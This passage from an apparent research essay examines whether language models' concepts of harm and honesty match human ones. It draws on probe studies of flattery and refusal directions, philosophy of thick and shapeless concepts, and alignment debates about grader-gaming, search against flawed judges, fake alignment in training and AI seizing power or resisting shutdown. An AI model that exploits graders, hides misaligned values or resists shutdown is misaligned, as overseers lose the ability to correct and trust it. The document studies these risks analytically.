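A probe may fail to transfer because the model has lost the information or because the probe used the wrong direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, distinguished these causes by training new probes on the altered statements. For negation, a new probe of the type that Levinstein and Herrmann had criticised did as well as before, so the fault was in the old probe rather than in the model's representation.

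Typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish did more harm. Across ten models, they all made true and false statements harder to separate, even for new probes. In one comparison, performance fell fastest in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Heavy typos can make a name unrecognizable and automatic translation makes mistakes, so people would also find some of the changed statements harder to judge. But a bilingual reader can judge an accurate translation as easily as the original, and translation lowered the scores even though the translated sentences were no less probable under the models than the originals.

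Honesty itself has proved harder to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth, covering definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the rest. This held even for ethics, although the examples were clear cases, such as telling a jury the correct information.

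The researchers then tested the probes on flattery. They asked the model science questions, asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these cases, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the material did well everywhere, so there is a direction that covers both truth and flattery, but training on truth alone did not find it.

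The model may not have been lying. Its first answer showed what it would say without advice, but deferring to someone with a doctorate in the subject can be a sincere change of mind. If it was sincere, a truth probe that detected no lie was correct. The flattery signal also differed more from the signals for other kinds of truth in models trained as assistants. A similar truth probe scored 0.74 on flattery in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the assistant version.

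### When the answer and the representation disagree

A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the concept, or may have it and not use it. For example, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and negated them, so that the old answer became wrong. The models changed their answer only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of the time. This could suggest that they do not understand "not".

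Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the answers of six openly available models with probe results on a simpler task, judging whether statements were true. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether negated statements were true. Several models still made poor use of this information in their answers until further training as assistants corrected the problem.

The same kind of training can also have the opposite effect. Training models as assistants made their answers worse on average when they were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well. In a further experiment, 2,000 labelled examples were enough to shift the answers toward the labels, while the probes' results barely changed.

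### Harmful requests that a model accepts

The same question arises when a chatbot carries out a harmful request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activity inside models at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input. A few fixed markers between these two points indicate that the user has finished. Removing those markers made the models refuse much less often, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at the markers.

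They compared the model's internal states for four groups of requests: harmful ones it refused, harmful ones it accepted, harmless ones it refused, and harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the request, the states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for refused harmful requests. At the end of the input, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. The state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the state at the end of the input seems to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

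Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the model's average activity for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and they found a refusal direction in a similar way. In Llama 2 the cosine of the angle between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean that they were the same. Adding either direction to the model's activity made it refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, the researchers asked the model to reply "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request, such as one for help baking a cake, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

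A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, asked what "refusal" means in a test where "No" is one of the permitted answers. The refusal direction makes words like "No" more likely, so an unchanged "No" about a cake proves little. The result for harmful requests is more informative, because adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No", as if the request were safe. A stronger perception of harm would have made "No" less likely, so the refusal direction evidently carries something else, perhaps little more than a tendency to produce words of refusal.

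Zhao and colleagues also retrained models to accept harmful requests and found the internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. In such cases the model has failed to apply the concept, but the concept itself may be intact.

Later studies confirm the separation. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found it in five families of models. But they also found that some disguised requests suppress the harmfulness signal itself, which then returns while the model is writing its harmful answer. In those cases, the model does fail to recognize the harm at first.

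*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the separation to a model that reasons before it answers, and repeated the steering test on other models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of one Qwen model's judgements. In a Llama model, it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the strength of the change and compared it with random directions.

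Reblitz-Richardson also tested what a refusal depends on. The experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which the model OLMo-3 gave opposite moral verdicts. Copying all the relevant activity from one request to the other shifted both the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse. Copying only the part that represents moral content produced 66 per cent of the full effect on judgement, but 24 per cent of the full effect on refusal. The sample was too small to establish that gap firmly. Llama 3.1 showed no such gap, with 79 per cent for judgement and 85 per cent for refusal.

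Deleting the refusal direction supported the same conclusion. OLMo-3 stopped refusing altogether, but its accuracy on moral questions hardly changed, falling from 75 to 73 per cent. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell further, from 75 to 60 per cent. A model can thus have a moral concept that its refusals mostly don't depend on, but this isn't true of language models in general.

### What a probe cannot establish

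A probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept it is meant to detect. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested harmfulness probes that had been almost 100 per cent accurate on ordinary prompt collections. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the phrasing, the probes classified only 18 to 37 per cent of the prompts correctly. They had learned typical phrasing and trigger words, much as early toxicity classifiers had.

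In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory forum report, Maruyama and Pace found that a harmfulness probe scored about 0.9 on a network that had received almost no training. Such a network has no concept of harm, so the probe must have been detecting the words of the prompts, which remain recognisable even after passing through random weights. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. They rose again as training progressed, which suggests that the network eventually learned something beyond vocabulary.

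This weakens Zhao and colleagues' clustering evidence, since harmful requests may cluster because they sound alike. But harmless requests that the models wrongly refused clustered with the other harmless ones, even though many of them presumably contained alarming words. The steering results are stronger evidence where the effect is larger than that of steering along random directions.

A probe may also read information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the model's activity along their most general truth direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident of correct answers. The model may therefore not use the general direction to decide what to say.

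Failures are no easier to interpret. A probe can fail where the model does not, as the probes for negated statements did. Refusal rates are ambiguous too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that a lower rate could mean the model's representation of harm is damaged, or that it is intact but the model does not use it, and that these two problems call for opposite remedies. The researchers tried to distinguish the two problems with a probe but withdrew the result because the probe did not meet their own standard.

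The experiments on reward models measured only scores, so they do not rule out that a model that rates gibberish above GPT-5's answers might still represent it internally as gibberish. Such a representation would matter to someone trying to repair the reward model, but it would not protect the system being trained, which learns only from the score.

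## How concepts such as harm and honesty differ from object categories

Toxicity classifiers and reward models make mistakes that look like those of image classifiers, but similar mistakes can have different causes. For step 5 of the argument to hold, harm and honesty must resemble "cat" and "car" in whatever respect makes image classifiers easy to fool. Harm and honesty differ from object categories in several ways, some of which strengthen the argument and some of which weaken it.

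### One word in the description of an operation

Take a photograph of a cat with 150,528 pixel values, and let an attacker shift each value by up to 8/255. People see the same cat, but a conventional network may now see an ostrich. Compare this with a change to a short text:

> A surgeon explained an operation and its risks to a patient, who was awake and thinking clearly. The patient agreed. The surgeon put her under anaesthetic and removed a small growth from her arm. The wound healed well.

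Most people would say the surgeon did not wrong the patient. If we replace "agreed" with "refused", the surgeon plainly did, although the other 37 words, the surgeon's movements and the state of the wound are the same.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 descriptions of successful operations, and the patient refused the operation in only one of them. A rule that approves every successful operation and ignores consent gets 99.9 per cent of the descriptions right. More descriptions from the same source would rarely reveal the fault. A classifier that learned this rule would approve both versions of our text.

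| | Photograph of a cat | Description of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Every pixel value, by up to 8/255 | One word in 38 |
| Do people notice? | No | Yes |
| Right answer | Stays the same | Reverses |
| Faulty classifier's answer | Changes | Stays the same |
| The fault | Sensitivity to something irrelevant | Insensitivity to something decisive |

If $h$ is the human verdict and $f$ the classifier's, the network fails on the photograph because $h(x) = h(x')$ but $f(x) \neq f(x')$. The text classifier fails because $h(x) \neq h(x')$ but $f(x) = f(x')$. Tramèr and colleagues call the first a failure of sensitivity and the second a failure of invariance. Reducing failures of sensitivity can increase failures of invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to resist small pixel changes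 were more prone to failures of invariance than undefended ones.

This would be worse for text, because adversarial training with a budget of one word would include the version in which the patient refuses, still labelled "did not wrong the patient". The training that corrects the model's error on the photograph would therefore teach it to ignore the patient's refusal. According to Tramèr and colleagues, excessive invariance arises because standard image collections contain features that predict the label too robustly. "The wound healed well" is a similar feature, because it accompanies approval in nearly every training case and remains in the description when consent is removed.

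A good classifier should not react to every change of wording. It should give the same verdict whether the patient "agreed" or "said yes", but a different one if she said yes because the surgeon had threatened her. If she had been unconscious and dying, the surgeon would not have needed her agreement. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe a similar series of reversals in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge it wrong, then learn that breaking it saved a life and judge it right, then learn that many more people died as a result and judge it wrong again.

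A verdict that flips after a small edit is a sign of a bad image classifier. A good moral classifier may also flip its verdict, because even a small edit can matter morally. Anyone who counts flipped verdicts as evidence that a harm classifier's concepts differ from human ones therefore has to check whether each edit made a morally relevant difference.

### Words, pixels and the size of a change

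A second difference is that researchers have an agreed way to measure changes to images but none for changes to situations. Changing "agreed" to "refused" replaced only one word, but it was a large change to the situation and reversed the verdict on the operation. Counting words does not work as a measure, since translating the whole description into French would replace nearly all 38 words and leave the verdict the same. A better measure would place the two operations far apart and the English and French descriptions close together, but whoever built it would already need to know a good deal about what makes an operation wrong.

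The image measures are also crude, since a small L2 change can alter what a picture shows, but they are good enough to define robust accuracy. Harm has no comparable measure, so failures are harder to count and to train away. This weakens the evidence for step 5 and also makes the problem described there harder.

A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* went further and doubted that robust classifiers are possible for many categories people care about, because the boundaries may be jagged at every scale. Another participant replied that a jagged boundary can still exist and be learnable, but that standard tools produce approximations which are accurate on normal cases and easy to defeat with artificial ones. The consent example supports the second view, because the boundary is abrupt but people can usually name the facts that put a case on one side or the other.

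Unlike pixels, words also don't vary continuously. No word is a thousandth of the way from "agreed" to "refused", and readers can see any word that has been changed. Text therefore has no equivalent of the invisible perturbation, apart from typographical tricks such as replacing a letter with a lookalike. The arithmetic that makes images vulnerable does not carry over directly.

This is a real but limited point against the analogy. If ten words in our description could each take any of 20 forms, there would be about ten trillion versions to search for one that a classifier misjudges. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers also consisted of discrete symbols. Discreteness mostly makes changes easier to see, which helps only if somebody reads the text.

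### When people dispute the right answer

People agree almost at once that a photograph shows a cat, but they often dispute whether a remark or a policy is harmful. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes of this kind involve "essentially contested" concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, rather than a failure to define terms. Such a concept names something complex that people value, so reasonable people can give its parts different weights. It is also open to revision as circumstances change. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use with respectable arguments. Gallie added that the sides trace their uses back to an example they all accept, to distinguish these disputes from cases where two groups use one word for two different things.

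Harm meets several of these conditions, and annotators of offensive language often disagree, as one would expect if harm is a contested concept. Where people dispute whether something is harmful, a model's verdict on it cannot show that the model's concept of harm differs from the human one.

Training on contested labels can still produce a concept that nobody holds. Suppose one rater calls an act harmful only if it was malicious, another only if it caused injury, and a third only if it violated someone's consent. If a developer labels each act by majority vote, an act is labeled "harmful" when it meets at least two of the three criteria. A model could learn that rule perfectly and still have a concept of harm that all three raters reject. On Gallie's account, a model that matched today's balance of opinion would also fix the concept at one stage of an argument that people expect to continue.

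However, nobody seriously disputes that the surgeon wronged the patient who refused. People can disagree about a concept's borderline cases, or about how much weight to give its parts, and still agree on many clear cases that a machine could get wrong.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

The philosopher Bernard Williams used the word "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as cruelty, courage and selfishness. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate an act but describe little about it. To call an act selfish is to criticise it and to say that the agent put their own interests first. Williams said that the world guides how we apply thick concepts, and that they guide what we do. His examples, as the philosopher Scanlon quotes them, include "lie".

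Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative aspects of such concepts can be separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes Stephan Burton's proposal that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". On this proposal, whether putting oneself first is selfish depends on the particular case. Benefiting oneself instead of seven other people may be selfish even if benefiting oneself instead of two is not.

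If Burton is right, a machine can learn the descriptive part of a thick concept much as it learns "cat", and will do well wherever that part is almost enough to decide the verdict. Its errors should be concentrated in cases where someone has put themselves first and the details decide whether that was bad. If the description and the evaluation cannot be separated, as other philosophers hold, there is no descriptive part to learn, and a machine that seems to have learned one has learned a substitute that happens to fit the training cases.

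Honesty may be an easier case than harm. The encyclopedia notes that it is uncertain whether "honest" is evaluative. One could define honest speech without any word of praise, as saying what one believes with no intention to mislead. Whether honesty is good on a given occasion would then be a separate question. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, reports an example from Dancy, a philosopher who argues that no moral feature counts the same way everywhere. Willingly telling a Gestapo agent the truth, even about the time of day, would be regrettable, although the answer would still be honest.

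This separation matters for training because raters who mark answers only as better or worse combine their views on whether a statement was honest and whether honesty was called for. A reward model trained on those marks can only tell the two apart by inference from many cases. A developer who wants a model to recognise honesty would do better to ask raters about honesty directly, and the descriptive definition gives raters something fairly definite to judge.

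### Whether there is a pattern to learn

John McDowell made the strongest claim about how evaluative concepts differ from others. Philosophers generally accept that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. The two operations obey this rule, since the patient agreed to one and refused the other. But in a passage that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell says there may be no way to group together exactly the things an evaluative concept covers in purely descriptive terms, however many examples we list in those terms. Simon Blackburn named this idea shapelessness.

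His argument goes in three steps:

1. If an evaluative concept were a description plus an attitude, someone could learn which cases it covers from the description alone, without grasping the point of the evaluation.
2. An outsider who doesn't grasp that point could not correctly extend the concept to new cases.
3. So the concept is not a description plus an attitude.

The usual illustration is an outsider to a strict sexual morality who tries to learn the word "lewd" from a list of acts that insiders call lewd. The outsider can memorise the list but cannot tell whether insiders would call a new act lewd.

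A machine trained on descriptions and labels looks very much like McDowell's outsider. If McDowell is right, it should do well on cases that resemble its training examples and make errors on unfamiliar ones, and more examples of the same kind should not fix these errors. This is the same prediction as in step 5, but the reason for it does not involve pixels.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that a moral concept must have a pattern or nobody could learn it. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, lays out their reasoning. People meet only a finite number of cases, yet they apply "right" or "cruel" to new ones with some consistency. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common at the descriptive level, which people have picked up. This pattern may be extremely complex, and it may be a list of alternatives. For instance, tennis, chess and patience might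 share no single property, but every game might have at least one property from a fixed set.

On this view a machine with enough examples and capacity could in principle find the pattern. Tsu is not convinced that there has to be one, and collects four other accounts of how people manage:

- Jay Garfield objects that finite minds could learn only a short, clear pattern, and nobody has stated one.
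- Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn what typical members of a category are like, which is why they take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than a robin.
- John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people learn generalisations with exceptions, such as that birds fly, and learn when to set them aside.
- McDowell's own answer is that competent speakers share a way of life, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or forgivable.

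Garfield's objection is much weaker now that neural networks routinely learn patterns nobody can state. Rosch's and Horty's accounts give the most specific predictions. On Rosch's account, a machine that has learned typical cases should classify typical surgical operations as acceptable and misclassify unusual ones. On Horty's, a machine that has learned generalisations with exceptions should fail when an exception is missing from its training data, for example because only one patient in a thousand refuses the operation.

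The experiments on networks reveal a gap in the argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, at least if we apply it to machines. They argue that a pattern exists, but a learner can be shown examples of one pattern and learn another. In the spheres experiment, the correct rule was a single comparison of distances, but the network learned a different rule that passed millions of tests. A finite set of cases always fits many patterns, so people and machines will extend it to new cases in the same way only if they treat the same things as similar.

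Tsu makes the related point that their argument depends on a measure of how similar two acts are, which they do not supply. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, yet people call both jade. Whether the two stones have anything in common depends on the measure. People may get their measure from a shared way of life, while a classifier's comes from its architecture and training. On this reading, adversarial photographs and the operation without consent both reveal a mismatch in what counts as similar. That mismatch is a better reason to take the analogy seriously than any resemblance between the inputs.

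Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness is unique to values. Words such as "pain" and "belief" may also cover cases that have nothing physical in common. Something similar seems true of photographs, since nobody can describe in pixel values what all pictures of cats share. Image classifiers would not work at all if concepts without a lower-level pattern were impossible to learn. McDowell's claim therefore distinguishes harm from "cat" less than it first appears to.

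McDowell's argument also applies less clearly to a language model than to the outsider he imagines. That outsider has only descriptions from a neutral standpoint, whereas a language model is trained on text in which insiders condemn, excuse and tease one another using the words at issue. The argument does not settle whether reading about a way of life is enough to share it.

### A network trained on moral cases

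When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged Dancy to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini tried this idea with a very small network that processed short cases one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill killed someone or allowed someone to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to label them as permissible or impermissible, then tested it on 267 others.

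The network represented each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the points varied most, although nobody had told the network which cases were alike. One case involved killing someone to escape a burden that others had imposed. The network labelled it impermissible, as its training required, but by one statistical measure of distance it was closer to the permissible cases. Guarini sees this as a way to understand how two cases can receive different verdicts and still count as similar, as an analogy between them requires. A different measure could give a different result, and Guarini concedes that choosing one is tricky.

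Guarini does not think the result supports Dancy's rejection of all principles. The network's behaviour is easier to describe with principles of limited weight, such as that killing counts against an act, but more heavily in some cases than in others. The experiment also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out which facts about a situation matter, because Guarini had already divided every case into an agent, an act, a motive and a consequence. A classifier that reads ordinary descriptions of operations has to learn that consent matters.

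### Labels with reasons and labels without

The difference that most favours machines is that people explain evaluative concepts at length. A photograph in a training set is labelled "cat" with no explanation of why. But people discuss consent in court judgments, medical guidelines, novels and arguments with friends, and they often say outright that an operation against a patient's will is wrong even if it succeeds. A model trained on such writing doesn't have to infer the importance of consent from one refusal in a thousand records.

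The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* applies the idea of natural abstractions to concepts such as betrayal, fairness and respect. To predict what people write, a model has to predict what they do, and much of what they do depends on these concepts. The post suggests that they are as useful to that model as "tree" is to a model that predicts landscapes. It concedes that fairness is not well defined, and claims only that models will learn it about as fuzzily as people have.

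This is a strong reason to expect language models to do better with harm than the networks of 2013 did with cats, and the improvement on quoted and negated hate speech is consistent with it. But the explanations are mostly in the general training text. When developers later train a reward model, they typically give it pairs of answers marked only as better and worse. Like the labels on photographs, these come without reasons, so the model may learn a simpler pattern that fits them instead of the concept explained in its earlier training text. Asking raters to record their reasons, and training on those too, would give the reward model more of the advantage.

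### What would count as a fair test of honesty

A model may have a concept and still give a wrong answer. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone, one of the two researchers who asked people to guess networks' labels, distinguished what a system knows (its competence) from what it shows under particular conditions (its performance). A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that researchers comparing people with machines should equalise the conditions by giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or adapting the task to suit each.

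Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, describe a case study in which a human point of reference distorted the interpretation of results. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* illustrates why such comparisons need care with the example of a driver watching for pedestrians, who draws on everything they know about how people behave, whereas a program trained to detect pedestrians has only that skill.

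The operation shows how easily a test can mislead. If we ask whether the surgeon "harmed" the patient who refused, a model's answer might be no because the wound healed well. Some people would also answer no, because they use "harm" for injury and "wrong" for violating someone's will. Asking whether the patient has grounds for complaint would show whether the model fails to account for consent or only applies the word "harm" more narrowly.

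The distinction between competence and performance can also become an excuse, since any failure can be blamed on performance. To prevent this, researchers should name the supposed obstacle in advance, remove it, and see whether the failure persists. KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, which is evidence against blaming its losses on too little search.

A fair test of how people and models judge honesty would give both the same agreed definition and the same facts about what the speaker believed and intended. Suppose a seller who bought her car yesterday says that it has never broken down on her, knowing that the buyer will think she has driven it for years. Her statement is true and she believes it, but she is misleading the buyer. If the buyer already knew when she bought the car, the same statement would not be misleading. If the buyer didn't know, and she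 said instead that the car had never let her down, she would still be misleading the buyer, because only the wording would have changed.

The test should contain many pairs that differ in a decisive fact and many that differ only in wording, and should count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are right. On the pairs that differ in a decisive fact, a model that calls everything honest gets half the verdicts right but passes no pairs, while a model that guesses at random passes a quarter of them on average. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately would show whether a model had become more consistent under rewording by ignoring facts.

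Researchers should score only cases on which people agree, and report disputed cases separately. They should then search for cases the model gets wrong, because a fixed list mostly measures ordinary accuracy, and put the same effort into finding cases that mislead people. Otherwise, they would be comparing the model's worst answers with people's typical ones.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model can recognise honesty in a described speaker. A skilled liar can do that too.

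## Whether a flawed concept leads to bad outcomes

Suppose a machine's learned concept of harm or approval differs from the human one, but the machine handles every input it would naturally meet. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the question of why failures on specially constructed inputs would then matter. One reason is that people may construct such inputs on purpose. A more important reason for alignment is that a system searching for highly rated plans may find such inputs on its own.

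### What a search does to a rare error

Imagine an AI system that draws plans at random, has a learned judge rate each one, and carries out the plan with the highest rating. One plan in a million is bad, but the judge rates it above every good plan. If the system draws $N$ plans independently, the chance that at least one is bad, and therefore wins, is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N$$

The probability is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 plans, 63 per cent for a million and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, and a test on 1,000 ordinary plans would almost certainly reveal no errors.

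The result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge rates bad plans above every good one. If bad plans get the same spread of ratings as good ones, every plan in the draw is equally likely to be rated highest, and the chance of a bad choice stays at one in a million however long the search lasts. In an intermediate case, where a bad plan is rated above 99.9 per cent of good plans, the judge chooses it only if the draw includes none of the remaining 0.1 per cent.

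| Plans considered | Bad plans beat every good plan | Bad plans beat 99.9% of good plans | Bad plans rated like good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | Practically 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% | Practically 0 | 0.0001% |

In the intermediate case, the danger peaks when the system searches about 1,000 plans. Searching more plans then makes it safer, because it finds good plans that outrank the bad ones. The outcome depends on which plans get the very highest ratings, and average accuracy does not reveal that. Reward models can resemble the worst case: gibberish outscored GPT-5, and the quality of answers eventually fell as optimisation continued.

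Real searches are also not random. An attacker who follows a gradient can find a rare error much sooner than a random search would, as the spheres experiment showed. But a system that considers only plans a sensible person might propose could encounter a bad one far less often than once in a million plans.

A system could also pick at random from the best-rated 1 per cent of plans instead of taking the top-rated one. If one plan in a million is bad, the chance of picking a bad one is then at most one in 10,000, however many plans the system considers. This method, called quantilisation, gives up some of the benefit of searching. It also requires bad plans to be rare in the pool, and critics point out that a pool of things people might try could include building a dangerous maximiser.

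### Noses and the most face-like picture

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could ruin the result. For example, a machine that had learned everything people value except their dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Katja Grace replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that this shows only what happens when a component is missing entirely, and that we can infer little from it about the small errors of a system trained on a lot of data.

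Grace compares human values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Someone writing down human values from memory might likewise leave out boredom. Grace thought that writing values down had seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people had kept the conclusion after the methods changed.

Grace also questioned whether a learned value system has to match ours exactly. People differ in their values, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and an AI system whose values fell within it would be no worse, on average, than another person making the decisions. Grace did not know how close an AI system's values would need to be to ours. She also allowed that a system that only pretended to share our values during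 training could have values arbitrarily far from them.

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI, answered on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When asked what he meant, he accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but he thought that if you asked one for the most face-like thing possible, the result would not look very human. He added that developers might be unable to aim a system at a concept it had learned.

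In the discussion that followed on LessWrong, commenters disagreed about what "most face-like" means. The generator behind Grace's examples turns random numbers into pictures. One commenter pointed out that setting those numbers to zero, the most probable input, produces a normal face. Others replied that the relevant picture is the one that scores highest with a network trained to recognise faces. Similarly, someone trying to write an excellent essay wants the one a good judge would rate highest rather than the most probable one, which might be a single word. A function that rates outcomes is useful because it lets a system choose between them, so it has to stay reliable when the system searches for the outcome with the highest rating.

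Grace's defenders answered that nobody makes faces by maximising a recogniser's score, and that her point was only that learned models do not leave out essentials. They also doubted that people would do better on Soares's test, since a picture designed to excite one person's face-detecting neurons as strongly as possible might look monstrous too. The monkey experiment gives this some support, because the pictures altered to excite neurons usually did not look like what those neurons prefer.

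Each side is right about a different kind of system. Grace has a good answer to the fear of a missing component, and her comparison fits a system that produces the kind of plan a decent person would, but not one that rates millions of plans and picks the highest-rated one.

Grace gives a separate reason to expect fewer systems of that second kind. If relentlessly pursuing slightly wrong goals leads to bad outcomes, customers will notice smaller versions of the problem and prefer machines that pursue goals less relentlessly. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that this incentive would probably still leave more goal-seeking than is good for society, because people other than the customers bear some of the harm.

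### Wanting a high rating and wanting the thing itself

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that the danger comes from a particular agent design. One part of the system proposes plans, another grades them, and the agent's only aim is a high grade. Such an agent searches for the grader's mistakes, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. Turner noticed that the problem seems just as bad when the goal is to plant flowers or play noughts and crosses as when it is to serve human values. He concluded that the design causes the problem, not the complexity of human values.

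He illustrates this with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her opinion of any plan that involves him, so the first child starts spending time near the gym. When that child becomes far more intelligent, he discovers that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head would make her rate a plan at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no reason to look for such tricks, since they have nothing to do with working hard.

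Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions that does not have to be right in every situation. Someone who values sweets reaches for them when hungry, plans trips to buy them and salivates at the word. If one of those habits disappeared, the person would still value sweets. The person also does not search for whatever would stimulate those habits most.

An agent that can think about its own thinking would avoid being fooled. If it wanted diamonds, it could predict that simulating a manipulative superintelligence might convince it that a useless plan made diamonds. It could also predict that this would produce few actual diamonds, so it would not run the simulation.

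Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Turner had moved the problem to an earlier stage. Somebody has to give the second child his values, and that process can go slightly wrong. The mother might produce a child who values challenging work, so he takes increasingly hard courses and his marks keep falling. A developer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones, and rewards the system for it, may teach the system to value pictures of diamonds, which it would then pursue with all its ability.

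Shah also doubted that an agent with its own values would avoid searching for errors in its concepts. A system running fleets of diamond factories might find a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. Even a 0.001 per cent saving is large at that scale, so as the system looks for efficiencies it keeps reaching cases where its concept of a diamond is uncertain. Turner answered that this agent may stumble on an error but wants to avoid it, whereas an agent that seeks high grades wants to find one. Shah also thought a grader could be good enough without being perfect, particularly if it saw all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

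Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that Turner's preferred design still contains the conflict, but in a hidden form. If the system's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, what the programmer sees as exploiting a loophole is, by the system's concept, a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes added that a grader can also keep working after losing a few parts, for example if it averages over a billion remembered patterns. The two later agreed that some of the dispute came from unclear wording. Turner had meant agents that mainly or solely pursue the grade, not every agent that grades its options. Another commenter noted that considering more plans makes a person more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to find one that fools them.

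Turner's distinction removes the danger that an agent will deceive itself by its own standards, but it does not help when those standards differ from ours, which is the issue here. An agent whose concept of harm wrongly excludes some injury would not count that injury as a reason to avoid a plan. Turner also explicitly limits his argument to how a trained agent makes decisions and excludes the use of a grader in training. Training against a reward model is a search for high scores, whatever the resulting agent's goals are.

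### A concept used as a filter

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares again argue that AI will lead to disaster. They say current methods produce systems with a tangle of strange motives, which happen to lead to good behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe in a much more capable system. In a long reply, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says the book does not rely heavily on the old worry about a missing component. Yudkowsky's concern is now that learned values, even if roughly right in training, would be most fully satisfied by outcomes very different from what anyone intended.

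Carlsmith responds to a claim in the book's fifth chapter that in a system with a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the system can always do slightly better by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith objects that wanting a little more of something is not enough to make a system try to seize power. Other motives or the risk of failing may outweigh that desire. The conclusion follows only if taking over is so easy that the system gives up almost nothing by doing it.

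His main reply is that developers can aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. They need not build one that they would trust to pursue its long-term goals without limit. He accepts that if a system pursued slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks rejecting rogue options tolerates more error, because the system uses a concept such as honesty to rule out actions, not as something to maximise. An honest person, for example, checks that a statement is not a lie but does not look for the most honest statement possible.

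Carlsmith imagines a system that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two people's concepts of honesty also differ on bizarre examples, yet we may still trust both people in an unusual situation. Similarly, an image classifier can label new photographs of cats reliably enough to be useful even though it is vulnerable to adversarial examples that would not fool a person. Carlsmith suspects that classifying new pictures correctly requires a less accurate concept than creating the most cat-like picture possible. Even if a system did look for the most "schmonest" action, he sees no particular reason why that action would be to seize power, since power is useful mainly for controlling long-term outcomes.

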